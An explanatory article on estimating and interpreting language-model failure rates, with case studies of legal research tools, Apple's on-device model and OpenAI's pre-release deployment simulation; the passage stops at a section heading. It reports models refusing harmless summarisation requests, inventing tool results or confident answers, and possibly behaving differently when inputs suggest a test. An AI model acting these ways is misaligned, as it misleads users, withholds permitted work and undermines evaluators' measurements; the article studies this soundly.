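# Measuring how often a language model fails in a particular way, and how long the measurement stays valid

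## What a failure rate is and how it is estimated

A failure rate is the share of a language model's outputs, in one particular use, that go wrong in one particular way. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer a piece of writing. A company that builds one into its help desk, for example, often wants to know how frequently it will make a certain mistake on the questions customers ask. The company can estimate this the way a factory estimates how many of its light bulbs are faulty, by testing a sample, counting the failures, and calculating how far off the count could be by chance. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but deciding what to sample and what to count is harder.

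An imaginary online shop has a support assistant that answers customers' typed questions. The assistant consists of a language model, standing instructions from the shop, and a search tool for the help pages. Most of its answers are right, but occasionally one contains a refund rule that the shop does not have, such as that opened headphones can be returned within 60 days. This problem is common enough to appear in official guidance. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), names five risks that developers should test for, and the first includes fabricated statements about company policies.

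### Fixing what is counted

A *failure mode* is one specific way of going wrong, defined precisely enough that two people would agree whether an output shows it. Inventing a refund rule is a failure mode, but that phrase alone is too vague to count as a definition. An answer might give the right rule with the wrong number of days, or offer a goodwill refund that staff do sometimes grant. The shop needs a written definition that settles such cases, perhaps "the answer states a condition, time limit or entitlement that appears nowhere in the refund policy in force that day". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguish a failure mode from a *risk*, which also includes the failure's probability and the harm it does. A failure rate gives the probability, but it doesn't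 measure how much a false promise about headphones harms the shop.

A *deployment* is a model as used in one application, with its system prompt (the standing instructions), tools, settings, filters and users. Its *input distribution* is the mix of inputs it receives, including how often each kind occurs. This mix differs between deployments. For example, a shoe shop's chatbot gets many more questions about sizes and returns than the chatbot of a shop that sells downloads.

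Anyone measuring a failure rate also has to choose the *unit of counting*. Suppose 2,000 answers come from 500 conversations, and 14 of the answers contain an invented rule. The failure rate per answer is 0.7%. The rate per conversation is 2.8% if the 14 answers are in 14 different conversations, and 1.4% if they are in seven conversations with two each. The unit can also be smaller than an answer. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test that the company ran on a search assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website. Resaro split every answer into separate claims, so that a reply about visas and passport validity counted as two, and checked each claim. Long answers count for more in a rate per claim than in a rate per answer.

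A *grader* then decides whether each answer shows the failure. The grader can be a person, an ordinary program or a second language model, and any answer it misjudges is counted wrongly.

Finally, the record of the test should name the model's *snapshot*, which is one fixed, dated version of the model. If the shop's software calls the model by an *alias*, a name that the provider can point at a new snapshot, the version that the shop tested in March may not be the one that answers customers in June.

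### The rate as a weighted average

Language models choose their words partly at random, and the same question can bring a correct answer on Monday and an invented rule on Tuesday. Each input therefore has its own chance of producing the failure when the model answers it once, its *elicitation probability*. Write q(x) for the elicitation probability of input x, and D(x) for the share of the deployment's traffic that x makes up. The failure rate R is the average of the first, weighted by the second:

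R = Σ D(x) · q(x), summed over all inputs x.

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give nearly the same sum for ordinary software. Their programs are deterministic, so each input either causes a failure or does not. They account for randomness by treating the random seed as another input. Averaging the yes-or-no results for x over the seeds gives q(x).

Suppose 5% of the shop's messages concern refunds, and the assistant invents a rule in 12% of its replies to those and 0.1% of its replies to everything else. Then R is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.7%. In January, when people return presents, refunds make up 20% of the messages, so R rises to about 2.5% even though the model, prompt and help pages haven't changed since December. A tester who wrote only refund questions would find a rate of 12%. All three figures are correct, but each applies to a different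 input distribution.

Changing any of the other ingredients also changes the quantity being measured, rather than adding error to the measurement of a fixed one. A new snapshot or a reworded system prompt changes the elicitation probabilities. A stricter grader, who counts a wrong number of days as an invented rule, is in effect working with a different failure mode and will report a higher rate.

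The sum also shows why a single transcript of a failure is little evidence of how often the model fails. Ray and Thakkar give the example of an airliner's terrain warning system. Automated testing finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and nearby ground for which the alarm sounds too late. The test case establishes the fault by showing that q(x) is above zero for one x. A certification authority also needs to know D(x), how often that combination occurs across the fleet, and the test case provides no information about it.

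### Drawing the sample and running the test

Software engineers called this kind of measurement *operational testing* long before language models existed. A tester draws test cases from the input distribution, called the operational profile, which describes which inputs users supply and how often, and estimates how reliable the program will be for those users.

Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, tried the practice on a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They had the correct label for every review, so they knew the model's true failure rates, which were between about 8% and 11% on three collections of reviews. They compared seven ways of choosing which reviews to check. On the collection where the model failed 7.75% of the time, 200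 reviews picked at random contained 16 or 17 failures on average, close to the 15.5 expected from the true rate. A method that favoured reviews on which the model was unsure found 85, and dividing 85 by 200 would give a failure rate of 43%. Such samples are good for finding bugs, but they give an unbiased rate only after a correction for how the tester chose them. Plain random sampling needs no correction, and it was often among the most accurate of the seven methods. This was an easy test, though, because every review had a single right label and failures were more than ten times as common as the shop's invented rules.

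For the shop, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Define the failure, the unit and the borderline rules in writing before looking at any outputs. Decide as well what rate would be tolerable, since that determines how large a sample the test needs. IMDA's view is that no universal threshold exists: a medical diagnosis tool and a general enquiry desk call for different levels of accuracy.
2. Sample inputs at random from real traffic, keeping the earlier turns of a conversation where a message depends on them. Before launch there is no traffic, and the shop must make do with realistic substitutes. A public benchmark, meaning a ready-made set of test questions, will do only if it resembles what the shop's customers ask.
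3. Run the exact configuration that customers meet, with the same snapshot, system prompt, search tool, filters and settings.
4. Grade every output against the written definition, and have people check a random portion of the grading.
5. Count the failures and divide by the number of units. Replies that timed out or came back empty are in or out according to a rule fixed in advance.
6. Attach an interval that shows how far chance could have moved the result.

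For the third step, IMDA recommends treating the whole application as a black box, after all the safeguards are in place, because that is how users will encounter it. Reid and colleagues argue more strongly that if the wording of a prompt changes or the developer adds a tool, "one is effectively testing a different agent". A tester who sends the shop's questions to the model alone, without the help-page search, is estimating the failure rate of a system the shop's customers don't use.

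Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a language model's choice of words. Testers often lower it to get steadier results, but this can change the failure rate they are trying to measure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it unless the lower temperature is itself the object of study. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly across questions between one third and one. At normal temperature it scores two thirds on average. At temperature zero, each chance rounds to zero or one, and the average rises to three quarters. If most inputs produce a failure only occasionally, the same rounding would hide many failures during testing that would still occur in the product.

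*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote the guide for tests of capability rather than bad habits, but the advice on record-keeping applies to both. Different providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, so testers should record the provider, the model version and all the settings. They should also keep the data they use to improve a prompt separate from the data for the final result. If the shop reads 2,000 answers, rewrites its prompt to fix the 14 bad ones and then measures again on the same 2,000 questions, the new figure will understate the assistant's failure rate.

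### From a count to an interval

The shop draws 2,000 messages, runs each one once, and finds 14 invented rules. The estimated failure rate is 14/2,000, or 0.7%. Another 2,000 messages from the same traffic might have given 9 or 20. A *confidence interval* is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Testers often don't report one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

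The textbook interval is the estimate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the sample size. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Miller recommended this interval in 2024, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) objected in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many tests are too small for it. They simulated tests with known true rates and checked how often the intervals contained those rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. The formula breaks down when the estimate is 0 or 1. If a test finds no failures, for example, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail.

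The textbook interval is also unreliable when the failure rate is low, even if the sample looks large. With one failure in 2,000 answers, it runs from −0.05% to 0.15%, but a failure rate can't be negative.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927. The idea behind Wilson's method is to go through the candidate values of the true rate, work out for each the standard error which that candidate implies, and keep the candidate if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The algebra gives

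[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 0.007 and n = 2,000, the middle of the range is 0.79% and the half-width is 0.38%, so the interval runs from about 0.42% to 1.17%. The interval extends further above 0.7% than below it, as it should, because a rate cannot be negative. If the assistant sends 50,000 answers a day, the shop should expect about 350 invented rules a day, though the evidence is consistent with anything from about 210 to 590.

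Arawjo's simulations also support using the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail rate at sample sizes from 15 to 100. The bootstrap, a popular technique that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, understated the uncertainty in nearly every case. The later work supersedes Miller's on this point, though Miller's formula still works well enough when there are plenty of both failures and successes.

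Suppose now that the 2,000 answers contain no invented rule. If the true rate is R, the chance of a clean run of n independent answers is (1 − R)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives R ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This is the *rule of three*: after n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For the shop it is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which at 50,000 answers a day still allows for 75 invented rules. (The bound is one-sided. The upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval is a little higher, at 0.19%.)

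The rule also gives the number of trials needed to show that a failure rate is below a chosen level. To show that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs roughly 470,000 in total. Few testers can afford that many graded answers, so rare failures call for methods other than plain counting.

Ray and Thakkar point out that the Wilson interval is valid only at a fixed sample size, a condition that is easy to break without noticing. A team that checks the interval after every hundred answers, and stops as soon as the upper end drops below its target, has many opportunities to stop on a result that is low by chance. The shop should either set the sample size at 2,000 answers in advance or use one of the newer intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops.

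### Why repeats are not new inputs

Running 200 real messages ten times each takes less effort than collecting 2,000 and produces the same number of answers, but it provides less information. A question that makes the assistant fail once will probably make it fail again. The 14 failures could all come from two messages that the assistant failed on seven times out of ten, and a new sample of 200 might include no messages like these, or five.

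The correction follows from the variance. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two answers to the same prompt. It is 0 if all prompts have the same elicitation probability, and 1 if every prompt fails either always or never. With k prompts and m answers to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

[ R(1 − R)/km ] · [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ].

The first bracket is the variance for km independent answers. The second is the factor by which repeating prompts increases that variance, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. For 200 prompts, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 2,000 answers are equivalent to about 364 independent trials. Fourteen failures in 2,000 such answers still give an estimate of 0.7%, but the interval widens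 from 0.42–1.17% to roughly 0.2–2.2%.

More repeats would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size from the 200 prompts approaches 200/ρ, which here is 400. Ten runs per prompt already give 364, so further runs can add at most 36. Miller reaches the same conclusion by splitting the variance into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers. Repeating shrinks only the second. Repeats do reveal which prompts tend to cause failures, which a single run of each cannot. Resaro ran each query once in its test of the airline assistant, and listed repeated runs among future improvements, both to identify such prompts and to get steadier averages.

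The size of the penalty depends on the data. Miller measured it for Anthropic's models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, which is grouped in almost the same way as the shop's shortcut. The standard error calculated with the grouping taken into account was 1.88 times the naive one, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a small Python library that implements Miller's methods, can do these grouped calculations.

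Answers can also be grouped without deliberate repeats. Answers from the same conversation resemble one another, and so do messages from customers asking about the same faulty kettle. If the shop's 2,000 answers come from 500 conversations of four answers each, and the correlation within a conversation is 0.5, the estimated failure rate is only as precise as one from 800 independent answers.

The figure of 364 is an approximation, and it is least reliable when failures are few. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples even Miller's grouped standard errors gave intervals that missed the true value too often, and only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups did well. If there are no failures at all, ρ cannot be estimated from the data, and the cautious approach is to count prompts instead of answers. If 200 prompts are run ten times each with no failures, the upper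 bound is then 3/200, or 1.5%, which is ten times the bound from 2,000 separate messages.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval accounts only for *sampling error*, the chance variation in which messages end up in the sample. It does not account for bias from sampling the wrong population. Suppose the shop has no traffic yet and asks its staff to write test questions, and a fifth of these concern refunds because the staff have been thinking about them. With the elicitation probabilities used earlier, the test will find a failure rate near 2.5%, while customers will experience 0.7%. Writing 100,000 questions instead of 2,000 would narrow the interval to about 2.4–2.6% but would not bring the estimate closer to the rate customers experience.

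*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards institute, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because it allows for the choice of questions. A failure rate is a quantity of the second type. But "similar" means similar to the questions in the test, and no statistical model can make the estimate apply to the shop's customers unless the questions came from them or from a source much like them.

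Resaro's test for Singapore Airlines was careful but still left this gap. The final set held 2,800 questions. About two thirds were synthetic, produced with the help of a language model, and the rest were questions from the airline's business units, altered to include the kinds of misspellings and synonyms that real users type. Such a set covers a broad range of questions and is a sensible way to find weak spots before launch. However, it does not show how often each kind of question comes up on the live site, so the share of wrong claims in the set is not the share that passengers will see. A tester who knows the true frequencies can close part of the gap by measuring the failure rate separately for refund questions and for the rest, then weighting the two rates by their shares of real traffic. This corrects only for differences that the tester has thought of. The weights will not help if,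 for example, staff write their refund questions in tidy sentences and customers write theirs in angry fragments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes another drawback of artificial questions, which is that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

Reid and colleagues discuss all of this as *validity*. An assessment is valid if it measures what its makers intend and they can trust the conclusions they draw from it for their particular goals. By this definition, validity depends on both the measurement and its use. The shop's 0.7% may be a sound basis for staffing the complaints desk this spring but a poor one for deciding whether to launch in a country with different consumer law.

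They distinguish five kinds of validity, following earlier work on educational and psychological testing and on AI. A confidence interval doesn't measure any of them. Content validity is how well the test covers the relevant cases, such as whether the sample includes gift cards and partial refunds. Construct validity is whether the definition and the grader capture the intended failure. For example, a program that flags every number missing from the help pages may not be detecting invented rules. A test has criterion validity if its result agrees with an accepted standard or a real outcome, and external validity if its result holds outside the conditions of the test. Consequential validity concerns what happens if the number is wrong and the shop acts on it, for instance by ending human review of refund answers.

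For tests on simulated inputs, Reid and colleagues propose multiplying the observed rate by a *safety factor* that reflects how far the simulation can be trusted. The factor is small for a well-checked simulation of a narrow task and larger for a complex one. With a factor of three, the shop's 0.7% becomes 2.1%. This allows for the possibility that the true rate is higher than the observed one, but they offer no way to calculate the factor, and the result should not be treated as a measurement. The method also fails when a test finds no failures, because the estimate stays at zero. In that case, the shop would do better to multiply the upper bound from the rule of three, which turns 0.15% into 0.45%.

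After a limited release, the shop can replace the guess with data. It can sample real customers' conversations and compute the *production rate*, the failure rate on real traffic after release. If the simulated questions gave 0.7% and the first month of customer conversations gives 1.4%, the right factor for that simulation in that month was about two.

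## Testing a deployed product from outside: legal research tools and an on-device model

The online shop can sample its own customers' messages, but most people who want to know a product's failure rate can't, because only the company that runs a product sees what its users ask. A law firm choosing a research tool, or a researcher checking a vendor's claims, can only type in their own questions and grade the answers. Two teams of researchers have worked under this restriction. In 2024 one tested AI tools for legal research, and in 2026 the other tested the language model that Apple supplies to app developers.

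### The study of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate the American market for legal research. Between October 2023 and January 2024 they released three tools that answer lawyers' questions in prose. LexisNexis sells Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters sells AI-Assisted Research, on its Westlaw platform, and Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on the company's how-to guides for lawyers. All three use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The vendors claimed that this eliminated or nearly eliminated *hallucination*, the tendency of language models to make things up. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

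Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested those claims. The group, from Stanford and Yale, assembled 202 questions and registered them in March 2024, before running all but one of them, so that it could not pick questions according to how the tools did. Forty came word for word from bar exam practice papers and an existing legal test set. The researchers wrote or adapted the rest. There were four groups:

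- General legal research (80 questions), such as bar exam problems and "What are the four fair use factors?"
- Questions specific to a jurisdiction or a time (70), where courts disagree or the law has recently changed.
- False premises (22), such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.
- Factual recall (30), such as who wrote an opinion or in what year a court decided a case.

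The researchers pasted each question into a new conversation in the product's chat window and saved the answer. For comparison, they asked the same questions of GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without giving it a legal database.

They called an answer hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. This definition covers much more than invented cases. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was hallucination-free in the vendor's narrow sense because it led to a real document, but they counted the answer as a hallucination. They also counted a case citation as false if it omitted the court where the legal citation manual requires it. They counted refusals, and correct answers that cited nothing, as incomplete.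 They counted all other answers as accurate.

Three graders with legal expertise scored the answers by hand, with one grader per answer. A fourth, who had the written criteria but not the earlier scores, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the earlier score on 41 (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Product | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Accurate | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
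|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 34 (17%) | 37 (18%) | 131 (65%) | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 34 (17%) | 128 (63%) | 40 (20%) | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 66 (33%) | 51 (25%) | 85 (42%) | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 87 (43%) | 17 (8%) | 98 (49%) | 47% |

The Wilson interval for the hallucination rate is 12% to 23% for each of the two products with 34 hallucinations, and 27% to 39% for Westlaw. The researchers slightly reworded 15 questions after registering them. Excluding those questions lowers the three products' rates by at most two percentage points.

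Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same failure rate per question (first column), but they are not equally reliable. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer, usually a refusal, to most of the questions. When it did give a complete answer, it was wrong almost as often as GPT-4.

Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's error rate is higher partly because its answers are longer. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances for error. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, lengthening its answers to 350 words would raise its rate from 17% to about 25%. Length could therefore account for roughly half of the gap between the two tools.

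### The dispute over which product to test

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, had no figures for Westlaw. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes the criticism that the study had compared another company's general research tool with Thomson Reuters' search engine for how-to guides. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at a law firm, asked the Westlaw tool one of the paper's example questions, why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the same-sex marriage case *Obergefell*. It correctly replied that she had not dissented. Lambert had a fair point about the choice of product, but he tested only one question, which came from a preliminary trial that the researchers had not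 counted in their results.

Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* added that the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its own content, which fits the large number of refusals. The post called for tests with "realistic, real-world queries". It also says that Thomson Reuters provided access to the Westlaw tool in the days before publication, whereas Magesh and colleagues say that access came after. LexisNexis used the unequal comparison to advertise that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of its competitor's product, under the title *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

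The researchers tested the Westlaw tool in the last week of May. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool, which Thomson Reuters had called the right product for the job, hallucinated about twice as often as the one the company had called unsuitable. It also gave more than twice as many accurate answers, because it attempted far more of the questions.

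Both vendors disputed the rates. Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told LawSites that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate, that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly, and that a new version of Lexis+ AI had come out in late April. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results do not cover the new version, so the 17% rate described a product that LexisNexis had already replaced when the study appeared.

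Thomson Reuters replied that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own testing, "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real-world questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. The company suggested that the researchers' figure was worse because their set included types of question that the tool rarely or never received.

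### How the mix of questions changes the rate

This reply is a claim about the input distribution, and it could be right in principle. The failure rate on a researcher's question set matches the rate for users only if users ask similar things in similar proportions. Suppose a tool fails on 30% of hard questions and 5% of routine ones. A researcher whose set is half hard and half routine will measure a failure rate of 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. If only one in ten of users' questions is hard, the rate for users will be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%.

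Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, because lawyers need research most where the law is unsettled, and because they wanted to check whether retrieval had solved hallucination as the vendors claimed. The set is good enough to test that claim, since 34 hallucinations in 202 answers refute "hallucination-free" whatever customers usually ask. They acknowledge that they did not mean to give an unbiased estimate of the rate across all users. That would require the true mix of questions, which only the vendors know. In October, Thomson Reuters (2024) reported that customers had run more than 2.5 million searches through the Westlaw tool. Public logs of conversations with general chatbots, which can sometimes stand in for private traffic, are a poor guide to what lawyers ask Westlaw.

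The study's published counts do allow a partial check on whether the mix explains the gap between 42% and 90%.

| Group | Questions | Lexis+ AI hallucinated | Westlaw hallucinated | Westlaw accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 20% | 34% | 45% |
| Jurisdiction or time | 70 | 19% | 41% | 44% |
| False premise | 22 | 18% | 23% | 73% |
| Factual recall | 30 | 3% | 17% | 7% |

Any weighting of the four groups gives an average between their lowest and highest rates. For the Westlaw tool, accuracy could reach 73% at most, and only if every question contained a false premise. A more plausible reweighting would drop the false-premise and factual-recall questions, which look least like a practising lawyer's daily work, but that raises the hallucination rate from 33% to 37%. Customers probably also rarely ask how one Supreme Court decision treated another, and the tool answered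 two of the 20 questions of that type accurately. Dropping those as well still leaves its accuracy at only 50%.

For Thomson Reuters' explanation to be right, its customers' questions must also be easier than the study's questions of the same type. That is possible, but some of the study's questions were already routine. Twenty asked for a well-established legal rule, such as the fair use factors. The Westlaw tool hallucinated on nine of them and Lexis+ AI on none. The company may also have graded more leniently than the study's researchers, who failed an answer for any false statement. Its reply included neither the questions nor the grading rules, so an outsider can't tell how much of the difference comes from the questions and how much from the grading.

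A law firm can run a sample of its own lawyers' past questions through the tool instead of reweighting the study's rates.

### Later tests of similar tools

People still cite the 2024 figures. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), a paper on legal AI, gives the range of 17% to 33% in its introduction. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study very nice but outdated, and calls people who cite it against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe". The article argues that legal tools have become much better since, which is likely given how far the underlying models have advanced, but it offers no new rate. Court records can't supply one either. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker counts only failures that somebody noticed, across many tools, and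 doesn't record how many answers lawyers used without trouble.

Newer tests have mostly covered other products. LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) describes how a panel of law librarians compared Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and a third product, Vincent AI, in February 2025. The panel used three research scenarios, which can reveal differences in style but are too few to measure a failure rate. Even three perfect answers would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%.

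In a larger test that October, the benchmarking company Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions on American law to three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and to ChatGPT, with a group of lawyers as a baseline. An answer was accurate if it was substantively correct and had no incorrect elements, a standard close to the Stanford one. Alexi reported 80% accuracy for its own product and 71% for the lawyers. The lawyers' score shows that a careful grader finds fault with many human answers too. Comparing Alexi's 80% with Westlaw's 42% doesn't measure progress, because both the products and the questions differ. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were all missing. The questions covered types that lawyers in private practice typically meet, which should bring the set closer to real use, although somebody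 still composed it.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, studied eight experimental systems rather than commercial ones, each combining a search method with a language model. They counted an answer as hallucinated if at least one of its claims lacked support. Hallucination rates ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%, depending on the system and whether the questions concerned European data protection law or a French-language civil code.

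Das and colleagues' most telling result comes from a second set of questions, written by an outside legal expert. On the first set, the best system on the civil code, which paired keyword search with OpenAI's GPT-5, hallucinated in 14 of 168 answers, or 8.3%. On 71 new questions about the same code, with the same category labels, its rate was 33.8%, about four times as high. Das and colleagues present the new set as confirming their findings, and the systems built on the small Llama model remained among the worst. But the GPT-5 system dropped from first of eight to joint fourth of the six they retested. Its rate on general research questions alone rose from 10.2% to 30.8%, so a different balance of question types does not explain the drop.

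### The model on Apple's devices

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited a language model that runs on the user's own device. Apple lets outside developers build it into their apps through the FoundationModels framework. Such an app typically has no server-side moderation and no larger model to fall back on, so the user sees whatever the model writes.

Apple's technical report gives results for the model with a private *adapter*, a component trained for one task such as summarising. Developers cannot use the adapter and get only the general base model, which has roughly three billion parameters. Pandey and colleagues tested this base model on an ordinary laptop through the public interface, using fixed sets of questions and texts. An automatic grader checked the responses for refusals and for wording that challenges a false premise.

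| Input | Number | Failure counted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a false premise | 110 | Confident made-up answer | 69.1% | 60.0–77.3% |
| Similar but answerable questions | 150 | Refusal | 0.7% | 0.0–2.0% |
| Harmless texts to summarise | 310 | Refusal | 18.4% | 14.2–22.9% |

(The last interval is for the difference from three comparison models of similar size, none of which refused any of the texts.)

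A typical false-premise question asked for a property of something that does not exist. An answer counted as confident if the model, when asked, rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100. This threshold excluded very little, because the model's stated confidence on ordinary factual questions averaged 98.8, whether it was right or wrong. The comparison models made up confident answers to between 7% and 26% of the same false-premise questions. They ran on remote servers, so part of the difference between them and the on-device model could come from how they were served. Apple offers developers a more permissive setting, but using it changed the outcome for only one of 304 texts in the summarising test.

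The inputs in the first row represent only false-premise questions. If 2% of the questions in a homework app have a false premise, and the model handles them as it handled the test items, then confident answers to such questions make up about 1.4% of all its answers. At 20%, they make up about 14%. Pandey and colleagues do not estimate the share, which will differ from app to app. The 18.4% is closer to a rate a developer could use, since people do ask for summaries of emails and news. It still depends on the researchers' mix of emails, news, technical questions and machine-learning articles, and an app that summarises only emails could have a higher or lower rate.

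The paper argues more broadly that auditors should test the configuration developers can ship, not the one the vendor benchmarked. Pandey and colleagues do not dispute Apple's published results, which may be accurate, but those results describe a system that outside apps cannot use and outsiders cannot check. The argument is strong, and it holds even if the base model is better than Apple's other configuration at some tasks. When the base model did produce a summary, it stayed faithful to the text 86.2% of the time, more often than any of the comparison models. The audit cannot show how large the difference between Apple's two configurations is, because the researchers had access to only one of them.

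The instructions and checks that each developer adds to the base model can also change the failure rate greatly. Pandey and colleagues tested a simple check in which the app asks the model the same question five times and declines to answer if the replies disagree. On 76 of the false-premise questions, confident made-up answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. The check required five times the computation and led to many more refusals. With it, the app answered only 28.2% of a separate set of factual questions.

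Pandey and colleagues did not record which build of the model or which version of the operating system they tested, though they plan to specify the build in the final paper. Apple can change the model in an update, so if another team ran the same 110 questions next year and found a rate of 50%, they could not tell from the existing records whether the model or some detail of the test had changed.

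## Replaying real conversations: OpenAI's forecasts for the GPT-5 series

Thomson Reuters had logs of what customers asked its legal research tool, and could use them to defend it. A company about to release a new model has logs only from the old one, so it can't yet measure how often the new model fails in production. OpenAI instead feeds the new model conversations that people had with the old one, and counts the failures in its replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this *deployment simulation* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used it to forecast failure rates for three models in the GPT-5 series, which runs ChatGPT, and compared the forecasts with the failure rates after release.

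### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Let the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
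4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle on a grading procedure for each failure mode, and apply it to every reply. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading procedure to real replies and compare.

In the earlier notation for the weighted average, the failure rate after release is Σ D_new(x) · q_new(x), where D_new is the mix of inputs the new model will receive and q_new is its chance of failing on each. The replay estimates Σ D_old(x) · q_new(x), where D_old is the mix the old model received. The forecast is therefore good if users have roughly the same conversations with the new model as with the old one, and if the new model behaves the same way in the replay as in the product.

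Each replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model or what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models, and software removed identifying details. The researchers left out temporary chats, chats by OpenAI's own staff and ChatGPT Enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from the coding product Codex and the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models.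 The results therefore don't cover an online shop's support assistant, which would use the API, but the shop could run the same procedure on its own logs before it switches to a new model.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 failure modes. Eleven are kinds of content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine are ways of misleading the user or brushing them off, such as inventing the result of a tool. The researchers counted failures reply by reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, and for the second group of nine it also read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the tested model writes before its answer.

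### How close the forecasts came

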